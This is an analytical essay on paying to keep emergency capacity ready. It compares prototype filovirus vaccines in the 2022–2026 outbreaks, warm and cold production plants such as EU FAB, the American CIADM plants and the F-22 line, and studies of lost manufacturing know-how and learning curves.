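In September 2024 NIH launched ReVAMPP, a network that applies the method to several virus families. NIH expected to spend about $100 million a year on it, subject to the availability of funds. According to Vanderbilt University's *Taking a proactive approach*, the network has seven research centres and a coordinating centre, and covers nine groups of viruses. That works out to roughly $11 million per group per year. Vanderbilt's centre gets $13 million a year for three years. Washington University in St. Louis has two centres, which get $15.6 million and $14.7 million a year, also for three years. The families NIH listed at the launch do not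 include the filoviruses, the family of Ebola and Marburg.

It is unclear how much of the planned $100 million NIH is still paying, and the signs are poor. In June 2025 it ended another preparedness network, the Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases. GHTC's *NIH's termination of the CREID network ended UWARN* (2026) records that this also ended a programme linking laboratories on several continents. Kozlov's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* (2026) reported in February 2026 that NIAID had received that instruction. The president's budget request for 2027 would cut NIAID by 27.4%, to $4.75 billion. In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers quoted in SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)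 called the restriction at odds with the network's mission. Like any other reserve, prototype research has a continuing holding cost, and a three-year grant leaves later years unfunded.

CEPI's 100 Days Mission is more demanding. It aims to have a safe, effective and accessible vaccine ready as little as 100 days after the discovery of a new pandemic threat, as CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, explained to Kelland in *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*. This requires knowledge of the dangerous virus families, agreed plans for manufacturing and regulation, and people ready to run the response. CEPI published a new strategy for this, CEPI 3.0, in February 2026 and is seeking $2.5 billion to carry it out, according to Hilleman Laboratories, one of its manufacturing partners.

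A single candidate costs much less. When Bundibugyo virus, another relative of Ebola, broke out in May 2026, CEPI committed more than $60 million across three platforms within two weeks, its chief executive told a London conference (Hatchett, 2026, *The 100-Day Imperative*). Of that, $8.6 million went to the Oxford candidate for animal tests, clinical-grade doses, the first human trial, and a master virus seed, the well-checked original from which a factory grows every later batch. Another candidate needed up to $8.5 million just for a factory to take over its production process and make doses for trials. Late-stage trials cost far more. At day 100, CEPI needed $128 million to keep its programme on track, according to its *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*.

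### Sudan virus and Marburg virus, 2022 to 2025

Regulators have licensed vaccines against only one filovirus, the Ebola virus formerly called Zaire. No licensed vaccine existed for Sudan virus, another filovirus, when it broke out in Uganda in 2022. The virus infected 164 people and killed 77, according to *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty*. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Ugandan health ministry planned a ring vaccination trial, in which vaccinators offer doses to each patient's contacts.

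In November, WHO's advisers picked three candidate vaccines for the outbreak. The review *Achievements and Challenges in Therapy and Vaccines Development of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers* describes the one they ranked first, which used the rVSV platform, a livestock virus altered to carry a filovirus's surface protein. The candidate had fully protected animals, but its Phase 1 trial took place only in 2023 and 2024. The outbreak ended before any efficacy trial started.

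The failed attempt left Uganda with research teams that WHO had trained for the trial in 2022, and from 2023 WHO kept vaccine in the country. When Uganda declared another Sudan virus outbreak on 30 January 2025, Kampala had 2,160 doses (Healio, *Health officials launch Ebola vaccine trial in Uganda after outbreak*, 2025). Officials checked the storage records to make sure the doses had stayed cold enough, and the teams took a refresher course (DevelopmentAid, *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches in Uganda*). The trial began on 3 February, four days from notification of the outbreak by the count in *Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial for Sudan Ebola virus* (Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues, 2026).

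Rwanda was nearly as fast against Marburg virus in 2024, although it had to import its vaccine, which was already in Phase 2 trials. Rwanda's regulator approved the import three days after the government declared the outbreak and authorised vaccination within ten days, according to *Aligning Licensure and Recommended Use to Expedite Vaccine Access*. Health workers and high-risk contacts received 1,710 doses.

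Both outbreaks were small. Uganda had 14 cases and four deaths, according to WHO figures cited by IAVI (2025), the vaccine's non-profit developer. Rwanda had 66 cases and 15 deaths. Nobody knows whether the vaccines helped. The Rwandan team did not directly assess the effect on transmission, according to *Targeted Medical Interventions for the Prevention and Treatment of Viral Hemorrhagic Fever*. In Uganda the trial formed 17 rings of contacts, and *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine* noted that its full results remained unpublished. An outbreak that ends after 14 cases gives researchers very little to measure. A vaccine held in vials can therefore be deployed quickly in several outbreaks without anyone learning whether it works.

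### Bundibugyo virus, 2026

Before 2026, Bundibugyo virus had caused two known outbreaks, in Uganda in 2007 and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2012. Developers had concentrated on its more common relative. The third outbreak began in Ituri, a Congolese province at war. WHO received the first alert on 5 May, but standard field tests often miss this virus, and confirming the cause took ten more days (Joi, 2026, *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak*). WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. The next day there were 528 suspected cases.

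CEPI reports that earlier work on filoviruses had left vaccine designs, blood samples from survivors and some early constructs. Within three days CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and trial specialists it had already set up. But the fast platforms had produced no substantial data on this virus, and laboratories had no quick way to measure an immune response to it. Even the samples they already had could not cross borders until governments and institutes agreed on terms.

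On 28 May, experts convened by WHO (2026) compared two candidates. They judged IAVI's vaccine more promising. It was built on the rVSV platform, which is also used for Ervebo, the licensed single-dose vaccine against Ebola virus. IAVI's candidate drew on older material from the University of Texas Medical Branch, but there were no doses fit for use in people, and the experts thought it would take seven to nine months to be ready for a trial of whether it prevented the disease. Oxford's candidate, built on the ChAdOx1 platform, had no animal data, but the experts thought it could be ready for such a trial in two to three months.

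The first part went as fast as they hoped. The Serum Institute of India made doses within two weeks of receiving the materials, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, a practice the industry calls manufacturing at risk. By the end of July it had stockpiled 620,000 doses, according to *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), an update from IPPS, the secretariat that tracks the 100-day goal. A volunteer in Oxford received the first dose on 24 July, 68 days after the emergency declaration. The same platform had taken 12 weeks in 2020, so six more years of experience saved about two weeks. Moderna's messenger RNA candidate also reached its first volunteer within 13 weeks of the first report to WHO.

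The next part took twice as long. On day 100, 25 August, both vaccines were still in Phase 1. WHO's advisers recommended them for efficacy testing in early November (WHO, *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances*, 2026). The first Congolese contacts received Oxford's vaccine on 30 November (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). That was 197 days after the declaration and six months after the experts had estimated it would take two to three months.

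By then the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths. *New Ebola vaccine trial launches as outbreak spreads in DR Congo* (UN News, 2026) put the count at 3,748 cases on 1 August, so about two thirds of the cases came after the Serum Institute had filled its stockpile.

Measured from the emergency declaration, this was no faster than the response to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. In that epidemic, efficacy trials began about six months after the declaration, according to IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak the world moved fast*. The 2026 response was faster in its earlier stages. WHO declared the emergency within two weeks of the first alert, whereas in 2014 the virus had been spreading for eight months by the time of the declaration. The first human trial also started in half the time it took in 2014.

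An earlier vaccine would not have prevented all the later cases. CEPI itself considers case reporting and contact tracing in the region too weak for an effective rollout. Hatchett notes that responders to the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the same area had a matching, effective vaccine from the first day and gave more than 300,000 doses. That epidemic still lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people.

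### Stopping point and activation time

The table gives the time from the declaration of the outbreak or emergency until people at risk were vaccinated in a trial. For Rwanda, it gives the time until the first doses were authorised.

| Outbreak and vaccine | Where development had stopped | Activation time |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda 2025, rVSV | Phase 1 done, vials in Kampala, trial teams trained | 4 days |
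| Marburg virus, Rwanda 2024, chimpanzee adenovirus | In Phase 2, doses abroad | Within 10 days |
| Sudan virus, Uganda 2022, rVSV | Protected animals, no human trial | Outbreak ended first |
| Bundibugyo virus, 2026, Ervebo | Licensed for a related virus, doses in the country, protection uncertain | About 5 months |
| Bundibugyo virus, 2026, ChAdOx1 | Platform ready, no data on this virus | 197 days |
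| Bundibugyo virus, 2026, rVSV | Early candidate, no clinical doses | 7 to 9 months, as estimated in May |

Six cases are too few to support a precise rule, and they differ in more than the state of the vaccine. Kampala has a university lung institute that could run a trial immediately, while Ituri has more than a million people in need of aid and many armed groups. Still, there is a wide gap between the first two rows and the rest.

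### Filled vials or a ready platform

IAVI's two vaccines give the cleanest comparison because both use the rVSV platform and target closely related viruses. The Sudan vaccine entered a trial in four days, while experts expected the Bundibugyo vaccine to take at least seven months. Trained teams in Kampala account for some of the difference, but most of the expected delay for Bundibugyo was the time needed to make doses. This suggests that a vaccine developer who stops after animal tests still has most of the wait ahead.

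In the race for a Bundibugyo vaccine, Oxford and Moderna both overtook the rVSV candidate, which WHO's experts had ranked higher. This doesn't show that a ready platform beats a tailored prototype, because rVSV is a platform too, and the only one of the three with a licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo. But in May it had no factory prepared to make a new version, whereas the other two had production capacity ready. CEPI announced an agreement with a factory only on 30 July, and that month MSD, the drug company that makes Ervebo, agreed to provide technical advice. The lead of Oxford's ChAdOx1 candidate may also be short. If the rVSV candidate keeps to the May estimate, it will be ready for an efficacy trial between late December and late February, one to three months behind.

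A fast platform also leaves questions that only prototype research can answer, such as how soon a vaccine takes effect. People in a vaccination ring may already have been exposed to the virus, so a vaccine has to protect them within days. *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases* compares two Marburg vaccines built on different versions of the same livestock virus. When macaques were vaccinated three days before infection, 75% survived with one vaccine and 20% with the other. A developer who designs a vaccine in 36 hours has to guess whether it will work that quickly.

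The case of Ervebo suggests that having vials of a Bundibugyo vaccine ready might not have saved much time in 2026. Ervebo needed no first human trial, and about 2,000 doses were already in the country in May, but it was unclear whether it would work against Bundibugyo. WHO advised against using it outside research, and its advisers backed an efficacy trial only on 31 July, according to Beaney (2026), in *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*. The trial opened in October. If a fully tested ChAdOx1 vaccine had been waiting for the same opening, its trial would have started only one to two months sooner than it did.

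That is probably too pessimistic. A vaccine made for the right virus would have given everyone a reason to open the trial earlier, and two treatment trials with protocols written in advance enrolled their first patients in July. But having vials ready doesn't help with funding or liability. At the end of July, nobody had committed money for the late-stage vaccine trials, and manufacturers had no protection from lawsuits if they supplied an unlicensed product afterwards.

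Bennett and Embry (2025), in *Preparing for the 100 days mission*, propose an option between stockpiled vials and an empty platform: libraries of vaccines taken through Phase 1 or 2 before an outbreak, with factories kept ready to produce them. For Bundibugyo, that would have meant a ChAdOx1 vaccine with human safety data and a master seed, but no stock of doses to store and replace. Given the Serum Institute's record, doses could then have been ready within a few weeks of the declaration, with the first human trial already done. CEPI's strategy may not get vaccines for other virus families this far. Hatchett described its goal as being as prepared for other high-risk families as the world was for Bundibugyo. If that preparation produced the same results next time, it would again miss the 100-day target by months.

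How far to develop a prototype vaccine depends mainly on how often the virus returns, and the earlier formula for comparing shelving with waiting gives a rough idea. This estimate assumes that development costs $8.6 million, which is CEPI's figure, and that storing and replacing a small stock of vials costs $1 million a year, which is a guess. Bundibugyo virus has caused one large outbreak in the nineteen years since its discovery, so the chance of one in any year is about 5%. At a 5% discount rate, the vials pay for themselves if they prevent an average of $37 million in losses per large outbreak. The 2026 response plan alone calls for $518 million over six months, so shortening that response by two weeks would save enough, even without counting the lives saved.

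For a virus that causes a large outbreak once in two hundred years, the threshold rises to about $295 million, the cost of nearly three and a half months of the same response. Few stocks of vials would meet that threshold, and funders would have to pay for many of them because nobody knows which rare virus will come next. The $8.6 million is also low because it builds on a decade of earlier filovirus research. Each candidate would cost more for a virus family without that history.

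Stockpiling filled vials therefore makes sense for viruses that cause repeated outbreaks. Sudan virus has caused six outbreaks in Uganda since 2000. The European Commission seems to agree, since in the summer of 2026 it invited bids to maintain a reserve of investigational vaccines against Sudan, Bundibugyo and Marburg viruses. For rarer viruses, and for engineered pathogens that nobody can match a vaccine to in advance, it is better to pay for keeping a vaccine platform ready for use and for some tested vaccines against related viruses.

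The choice looks different for software, because a bank can copy a finished voice detector in minutes, while the first doses of a vaccine take months to make. The bank would still have to check that the detector doesn't lock out real customers, much as a vaccine has to go through human trials, and that check could easily become the longest delay. When Moderna changed its Covid-19 vaccine to match the omicron variant, regulators approved it in nine weeks because they could rely on what they already knew about the platform. Banks could likewise test one detector thoroughly in quiet times and agree in advance on a much shorter test for its successors.

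## Production capacity kept warm or left cold

The Serum Institute of India could make Bundibugyo doses within two weeks partly because it is a large commercial vaccine maker whose plants were already running. Most countermeasures have no such factory, so a government that wants one must pay for it between emergencies, either as warm capacity or on cold standby. Warm capacity stays staffed and supplied, and runs at a low rate or makes other products. On cold standby, the owner shuts the factory down and preserves it for a restart.

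### What each kind of plant keeps

A vaccine plant kept warm employs operators, engineers and quality inspectors all year. They make batches for customers or clinical trials, and each batch shows whether the equipment still works, which is evidence regulators want. Before a plant can supply a vaccine to the public, its staff must validate the process by running it repeatedly and showing that quality holds up at high volume. Managers also stock materials that take a long time to arrive and watch for suppliers in trouble.

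A cold plant keeps its building, tools and records, such as drawings, operating instructions and old test results. Upkeep is cheap because almost nobody works there. Activation is expensive because the owner has to hire and train a workforce, find suppliers again, replace parts that nobody makes any more, and repeat the validation. Some of the old workers' skill was never written down, so the new workers have to work it out again.

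A plant can also be somewhere in between, with modern equipment, a small staff and no regular work. It costs much less than a warm one and may still pass for warm at an inspection. The American vaccine plants described below were in this state when Covid-19 arrived, and they performed more like cold plants.

### When warmth is worth its cost

Suppose a government already has a plant and must decide how to keep it. As before, λ is the yearly chance that the plant is needed, and L is the loss for each month without its output. Let W be the yearly cost of keeping it warm and C the yearly cost of keeping it cold. M is the number of months from activation to reliable production, and S is the start-up cost. The expected yearly costs are:

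- Warm: W + λ(S_warm + L·M_warm)
- Cold: C + λ(S_cold + L·M_cold)

Warm capacity is therefore cheaper when

λ × [L(M_cold − M_warm) + S_cold − S_warm] > W − C.

Keeping the plant warm is cheaper when the yearly chance of needing it, multiplied by everything a faster start saves, exceeds the extra yearly cost of keeping it warm. The discount rate doesn't affect this comparison, because the government pays for upkeep over the same years in both cases and for start-up on the same day. It would matter if the plant did not exist yet.

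Take a vaccine plant that costs $45 million a year to keep warm and $5 million to keep cold, and suppose that being warm saves six months. If an emergency has a 2% chance of occurring each year, the extra $40 million is worth paying when the plant's output would prevent losses of more than $333 million a month. If a cold start also costs $300 million more than a warm one, the threshold falls to $283 million. For an emergency with a yearly chance of 0.2%, and ignoring start-up costs, it rises to $3.3 billion a month. (The $45 million is the middle of an American estimate discussed below, and the other figures are invented.)

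M has to include the months lost to spoiled batches, because a plant that starts quickly but makes unusable vaccine has not saved any time.

### EU FAB: 49 cents a dose

The clearest price for keeping capacity warm comes from the European Union. In June 2023 it announced contracts for EU FAB, a network of vaccine plants in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain that reserves capacity for 325 million doses a year. The budget is €160 million a year, according to *EU4Health call to guarantee a fast response to future health emergencies* (2022) by HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the contracts.

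For this fee, the companies keep their facilities up to date, train their staff and monitor their supply chains, with stockpiles where necessary, as HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023) explains. The network covers three types of vaccine. Pfizer's plants in Ireland and Belgium make messenger RNA vaccines, Bilthoven Biologicals in the Netherlands makes vaccines carried by a harmless virus, and three Spanish firms make protein vaccines. The fee doesn't cover any doses, which the European Commission would buy in an emergency under separate contracts that set the delivery dates.

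Dividing the budget by the capacity gives about €0.49 per reserved dose per year. With a 2% yearly chance of an emergency, the EU would pay for fifty years on average before it needed the plants, so the fees would come to about €25 for each dose of yearly capacity, on top of the price of the vaccine. The fee per usable dose is probably higher, because the next disease may suit only one type of vaccine. If only a third of the capacity were usable, the fee would be about €1.50 per usable dose per year.

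That is still cheap. With a 2% chance of an emergency each year, the network pays for itself if it prevents €8 billion of losses per emergency, roughly what the EU economy produces in four hours. Its size is a bigger limitation, because giving two doses to each of the EU's about 450 million people would take nearly three years at the reserved rate. EU FAB can only supplement the much larger commercial production that a pandemic would bring about.

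The EU appears never to have activated the network. The European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations of the Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025) found in March that the EU had not yet used its legal framework for emergency supplies of medical products. In July the Commission's *Preparing the EU for the next health crisis* (2025) still described EU FAB as a reserve that could be activated rapidly, though no emergency has yet tested how rapidly. The published price is a budget figure, since neither the companies nor the EU disclosed the terms, as Fick reported for Reuters in *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*. One of the Spanish firms, Reig Jofre, told her that its reservation ran for four years and could be extended to eight. The first term therefore ends in 2027, the last year of the EU health programme that pays for it.

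The Commission is now trying the model on simpler products. In 2026 HERA, its health emergency department, planned a pilot that would spend €34 million over three years on protective masks and medical gloves. The suppliers would hold stock as well as reserve capacity. Stock is a sensible addition because hospitals can use it while factories increase their output, which takes time even when a factory is kept warm.

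### The American plants that had no work

The United States tried something similar a decade earlier, with much worse results. Vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic was not widely available until after the virus had spread, so in 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services set up three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing (CIADMs). Each had to be able to make 50 million doses of pandemic influenza vaccine within four months of receiving the virus strain. Between emergencies, the centers would make small batches for other developers and train workers.

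The government paid for the buildings and equipment but for very little work. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, details the spending, shown below in millions of dollars.

| Site | Government spending on set-up | Site's own share | Government orders before Covid-19 | Capacity reserved for Covid-19, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent, Baltimore | 136.7 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 506.4 |
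| Texas A&M University | 176.7 | 112.0 | 1.1 | 272.4 |
| CSL Seqirus, North Carolina | 89.6 | 30.9 | 0 | Left in 2018 |
| Total | 403.0 | 204.9 | 33.2 | 778.8 |

Orders before the pandemic averaged about $4 million a year for the whole programme. Officials from the programme and one of the sites told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. By that estimate, the orders covered less than 5% of the $90 million to $180 million needed each year for the three plants. EU FAB's budget works out to about €27 million for each of its six plants, close to the bottom of the American range, although those plants presumably also earn money from their ordinary products.

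In 2018 an internal review found that two of the three CIADM plants were using none of their available capacity, and the third was using 7%. A similar plant built for the Defense Department was using about 38%, which the reviewers also considered far too low. Only two of the CIADM plants ever received orders, and they both had orders at the same time for only 18 months.

Some of this was foreseeable. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014) found that stakeholders were unsure whether the plants would have enough demand or money, though officials said they expected enough of both. The plants could take commercial work between emergencies, but drug companies were reluctant to use them. The companies feared that the government would push them out in an emergency, and they risked delays because the plants had no record of making approved products.

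The department's budgets for 2018 to 2020 left out the upkeep money the programme's managers had sought. The managers avoided declaring plants ready to provide services, because that would have obliged them to pay readiness fees they could not afford. The lack of orders also made oversight harder, since inspectors have difficulty judging an idle plant.

When Covid-19 came, the government spent nearly $779 million to reserve the two remaining plants. Keeping a plant ready would have cost $30 million to $60 million a year, so the same sum would have kept both ready for six to thirteen years. Some of that spending would have been necessary anyway, but the years of low upkeep had saved less than they seemed to.

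Even with the money, the plants could not gain experience quickly enough. They had to create quality systems before they could start, and according to GAO, officials said the staff were "learning in real time". The small trial batches they had made earlier had not prepared them well for commercial volumes. At Emergent, ingredients of AstraZeneca's vaccine contaminated Johnson & Johnson's. The plant stopped production from April to July 2021, and the government and the company agreed to end the contract that November. A House of Representatives investigation reported in May 2022 that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine was wasted at Emergent, which is more than EU FAB's yearly capacity. Auditors also found inconsistent records at Texas A&M's main subcontractor.

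According to GAO, the plants had too little regular work to learn to produce reliably on a large scale. This explanation is partly convincing, but much of the evidence comes from the officials who ran the programme, and they had an interest in blaming a shortage of money. Emergent's management may also have been at fault. Making two companies' vaccines in the same plant also creates a risk of contamination that more regular work beforehand would not have removed. Still, both active plants had quality problems, so it is hard to blame the failure on one badly run company.

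The department announced the end of the programme in 2022 and replaced it with a consortium called BioMaP. A fully equipped plant had proved a poor reserve. In terms of the break-even formula, the government had paid for the short M of a warm plant while spending little more than C on upkeep.

### The F-22: cheap tools, expensive restart

Military aircraft show what happens when production stops completely. In April 2009 the Secretary of Defense decided to end production of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, at 187 aircraft, with the last due for delivery in early 2012. The Air Force had already asked RAND, a research organisation, to compare ways of ending or continuing production. RAND's report, *Ending F-22A Production* (Younossi, Brancato and colleagues, 2010), covers four options.

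| Option | Main costs if no more aircraft are needed | Main costs if more are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down for good | Disposing of tools, clearing factories, closing contracts | A new start without most of the tools |
| Shut down, then restart | The same closing work, plus storage of production tools | Rehiring, approving suppliers again, slower work on the first aircraft |
| Warm production | A few expensive aircraft each year | Raising the rate on a working line |
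| Continued production | Aircraft the Air Force does not want | Little beyond the aircraft themselves |

Keeping a line warm and restarting a cold one both raise the price of an aircraft, but for different reasons. A warm line builds few aircraft, so each one carries a larger share of the factory's fixed costs. A restarted line can build at a higher rate, but its workers have lost practice, and RAND's cost model assumes they retain only part of the experience gained on earlier aircraft. Suppose labour per aircraft falls by 15% each time total output doubles. If a gap makes workers as slow as they were when the line had built only a quarter as many aircraft, the next one takes 38% more labour than it would have without the gap.

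RAND also surveyed suppliers about a two-year production gap, since an aircraft factory can't restart without them. Some also made parts for the F-35, a newer fighter then entering production, and that work could keep their factories going. Others made products that few customers needed. The critical suppliers in RAND's follow-up study, *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (Graser, Brancato and colleagues, 2011), include a maker of thin films and a university's nuclear research centre.

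Congress had asked for this second study to get a plan for storing the tools so that production could resume. The Air Force needed many of them anyway to make spare parts and repair the existing fleet, so the only extra cost was keeping the tools used solely for production. Storage is cheap because a steel assembly fixture needs little more than a dry container and a label. The Air Force sent the tools to an Army depot in California.

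Restarting the line would have been far more expensive. Press reports of RAND's work put the cost of 75 more aircraft after a restart at about $17 billion, or $227 million each. In 2017 the Air Force told Congress that 194 more would cost about $50 billion, including about $9.9 billion in start-up costs, much of it for redesigning obsolete subsystems. The Air Force expected the first new aircraft in the middle or late 2020s, so activation would have taken most of a decade.

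The two estimates are based on different numbers of aircraft, gap lengths and price years, so the difference between them does not measure how fast the reserve decayed. They suggest that an early estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a restart years later. While RAND's first study was awaiting publication, an Air Force review found that a restart would need substantially more tools than the study had assumed. Storing tools also doesn't prevent obsolescence, because a well-preserved fixture is no help in fitting a computer whose chips are no longer made.

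The start-up cost is about $51 million per aircraft when spread over all 194, but would be $132 million if spread over only 75. A restart is therefore much less attractive when the need is small, and a society that keeps capacity cold may hesitate to activate it for anything short of a major emergency.

A warm line that built five aircraft a year, at $50 million more per aircraft than at the normal production rate, would cost an extra $250 million a year. If it avoided the whole $9.9 billion start-up bill, it would be worth keeping at a yearly chance of needing the line of just over 2.5%, even before counting the years of delay. This assumes that the Air Force wants the five aircraft. If it has no use for them, the extra cost is their full price of $227 million each, or over $1 billion a year, and the yearly chance would have to exceed 11%.

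The Obama administration had repeatedly rejected buying more F-22s, so closing the line was reasonable given how many it thought were needed. Foreign buyers might have kept the line warm at their own expense, but Congress had banned exports. Like the CIADM plants, the F-22 line lacked regular customers, in this case because of deliberate policy.

### Regular use and what it costs to interrupt it

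Capacity in regular commercial use is better than a dedicated idle plant when the everyday product needs the same equipment and skills as the emergency one, on a similar scale. Customers then pay for most of the upkeep, and each delivery gives some evidence that the plant works. The CIADM plants' trial batches were too small to meet the scale condition. Pfizer's messenger RNA plants should meet it as long as their ordinary products keep selling.

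The formula needs two additions for a plant with customers. Its income, R, reduces the yearly cost from W to W − R. But an emergency interrupts its ordinary production, and the resulting loss, X, counts against it. Warm capacity is now cheaper than cold when

λ × [L(M_cold − M_warm) + S_cold − S_warm − X] > W − R − C.

Taking over a commercial plant costs money only in an emergency, so it is usually a smaller burden than it looks. Suppose that a year-long takeover costs the plant's customers $1 billion in lost sales. With a 2% yearly chance of an emergency, the expected cost is $20 million a year, less than half of the $45 million a year needed to keep a dedicated plant ready. The dedicated plant would be cheaper only if the takeover cost more than $2.25 billion. This assumes that the commercial plant otherwise covers its costs and can start equally fast.

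The drug companies that avoided the CIADM plants were behaving sensibly. A government can tolerate a 2% chance of losing $1 billion, but that risk is frightening for a small firm, especially if nobody has promised to compensate it. Staying away kept the firms out of the plants that the government was most likely to take over, although American law lets the government put its orders first at any company in an emergency. A government that wants commercial users in its reserve therefore has to promise compensation before they arrive, and on these figures it can afford to do so.

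If the plant's ordinary product is a medicine, patients may go without it while the plant makes something else. The owner can reduce that harm by stockpiling a few months' supply or choosing an ordinary product that other factories also make. Where neither is possible, a dedicated plant may be justified, but it still has to make regular batches, and the government will have to buy them.

Regular use also doesn't create spare capacity by itself. A vaccine plant can switch from one product to another, but a mask factory's everyday customers are hospitals, which would need more masks than usual in an epidemic. If the factory already runs day and night, a contract with it doesn't add to the total supply. The government has to pay for idle machines or unused shifts on top of the everyday work. VaxThera, a Colombian vaccine company, is planning a plant with spare capacity. It would make up to 250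 million doses a year normally and 600 to 700 million in "pandemic mode", according to The Brussels Times' *EU-backed vaccine facility aims to cut Latin America’s reliance on imports* (2026).

Defences against AI-enabled fraud and cyberattacks are often more like masks than vaccines, in that everyday demand keeps capacity in use. A company that screens calls for cloned voices every day has practised engineers and working servers, and its customers pay for them. But if a new voice generator defeats many banks' checks in the same week, those customers will need all of the company's engineers just as everyone else asks for help. To help banks that aren't already customers, a government would have to pay for additional engineers and servers, and give the engineers enough ordinary work to stay in practice.

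## What know-how is lost when production stops

A company can store its tools and drawings for decades, but when production stops, its workers retire, move to other jobs and forget how to do the work. Software teams can lose knowledge in the same way.

### Why manuals are incomplete

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner who memorised the physics would still fall off. A factory drawing gives a part's dimensions, but a machinist learns only from practice how a tool sounds when it is about to spoil the part.

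Other knowledge could be written down but never is. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a RAND study of weapon production lines that had closed and reopened, gives examples from Army ammunition plants. Managers had sometimes approved process changes as waivers, so the changes might never have appeared in the official specification. The Army could find nobody who had ever run the line for one 16-inch shell, which was last made in the 1950s.

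The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Polanyi's idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers told them that the work depended on judgement, which newcomers picked up from experienced colleagues. The historical record supported this. The Soviet Union knew a great deal about the first American bombs from its spies, and Britain from its scientists who had worked on them, yet both took longer than the Manhattan Project to build their own, though both were also poorer and recovering from a war. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation passed without anyone designing such weapons, a country that wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

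Training is slow even with experienced colleagues at hand. A physicist quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) says it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design.

### How fast experience fades

Factories usually need less labour for each unit as they build more of them. The learning curve describes this with the formula

H = A × E^(−b)

where H is the labour hours for a unit, A is the hours for the first unit, and E is experience, which in the simplest version is the unit's place in the sequence. Each doubling of E cuts the hours by the same share, 1 − 2^(−b), which economists call the learning rate. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so when the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512.

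This version assumes that experience never fades, which Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) tests on the L-1011 airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, at rates that varied from 4 to 42 a year. The first 112 aircraft fit an ordinary learning curve with a rate of 30%, and by the 112th, labour had fallen to about a sixth of what the first aircraft took. Labour hours per aircraft then rose, and kept rising for a while after output recovered. Benkard found that neither a 1977 strike, nor the scale of production, nor the cost of changing its pace explained the rise well.

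He then let experience fade by setting each month's E to a fixed share of the previous month's, plus the aircraft built that month. The best estimate of the share was 0.96, so only 61% of the experience at the start of a year remained at the end. Adding this share to the model cut its squared error by more than three quarters. Experience also carried over only partly between versions of the same aircraft. When Lockheed introduced a model with a shorter fuselage, only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped with the old ones.

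Firms lose know-how when workers leave or change jobs, as well as when individuals forget. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get them back. Its union contract also let senior workers claim the jobs of junior ones, so a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. A firm with a stable workforce may lose know-how more slowly.

With forgetting included, the estimated learning rate rises to between 35% and 40%. At those rates, a one-year halt would raise the labour for the next aircraft by 36% to 43%. A five-year halt would leave less than 9% of the experience, and the next aircraft would take 4.6 to 6.1 times as many hours as the last. Lockheed never stopped the line for anything like that long, so the five-year figures go well beyond the data, and firms that did stop lost less.

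### What happened when weapon lines reopened

Birkler and his co-authors at RAND found seven programmes that had stopped and restarted: the B-1 bomber, the C-5 and Jetstar transports, the OV-10 and U-2R reconnaissance aircraft, a Navy helicopter and the Maverick missile. They added data from four more aircraft whose manufacturers had planned a restart. For major aircraft, the first delivery came about three years after the restart contract, one or two years sooner than in the original programme.

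The restart also needed less labour. One-time work, such as setting up the tools, took about 10% of the original hours, although that figure comes from just two aircraft. The table gives averages for the recurring work on each unit.

| Type of labour | First restarted unit, as a share of the original first unit | Original unit that took the same labour | Learning rate, original → restart | Cases |
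|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 52% | 11th | 20% → 12% | 10 |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 6th | 24% → 16% | 4 |
| Tooling | 40% | 7th | 31% → 26% | 3 |
| Engineering | 29% | 21st | 39% → 21% | 3 |

This is a good result compared with starting from nothing, but a large loss compared with never stopping. If a line had built 200 aircraft at a 20% learning rate and then restarted at the level of the 11th, the next aircraft would need about two and a half times as much production labour as it would have without the break. The line would also improve more slowly than it did the first time, because the worst early problems were already solved.

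The length of the gap made little difference to recurring labour. Manufacturers at a RAND workshop in 1992 agreed that any loss happens in the first year or two. This seems inconsistent with Benkard's steady loss of 4% a month. The explanation is probably that some of the learning is preserved in corrected drawings and better tools, which survive a closure, while the rest consists of workers' skills, which are soon lost. If so, Benkard's rate is a reasonable guide to the first year of a pause but greatly overstates the loss by the tenth year.

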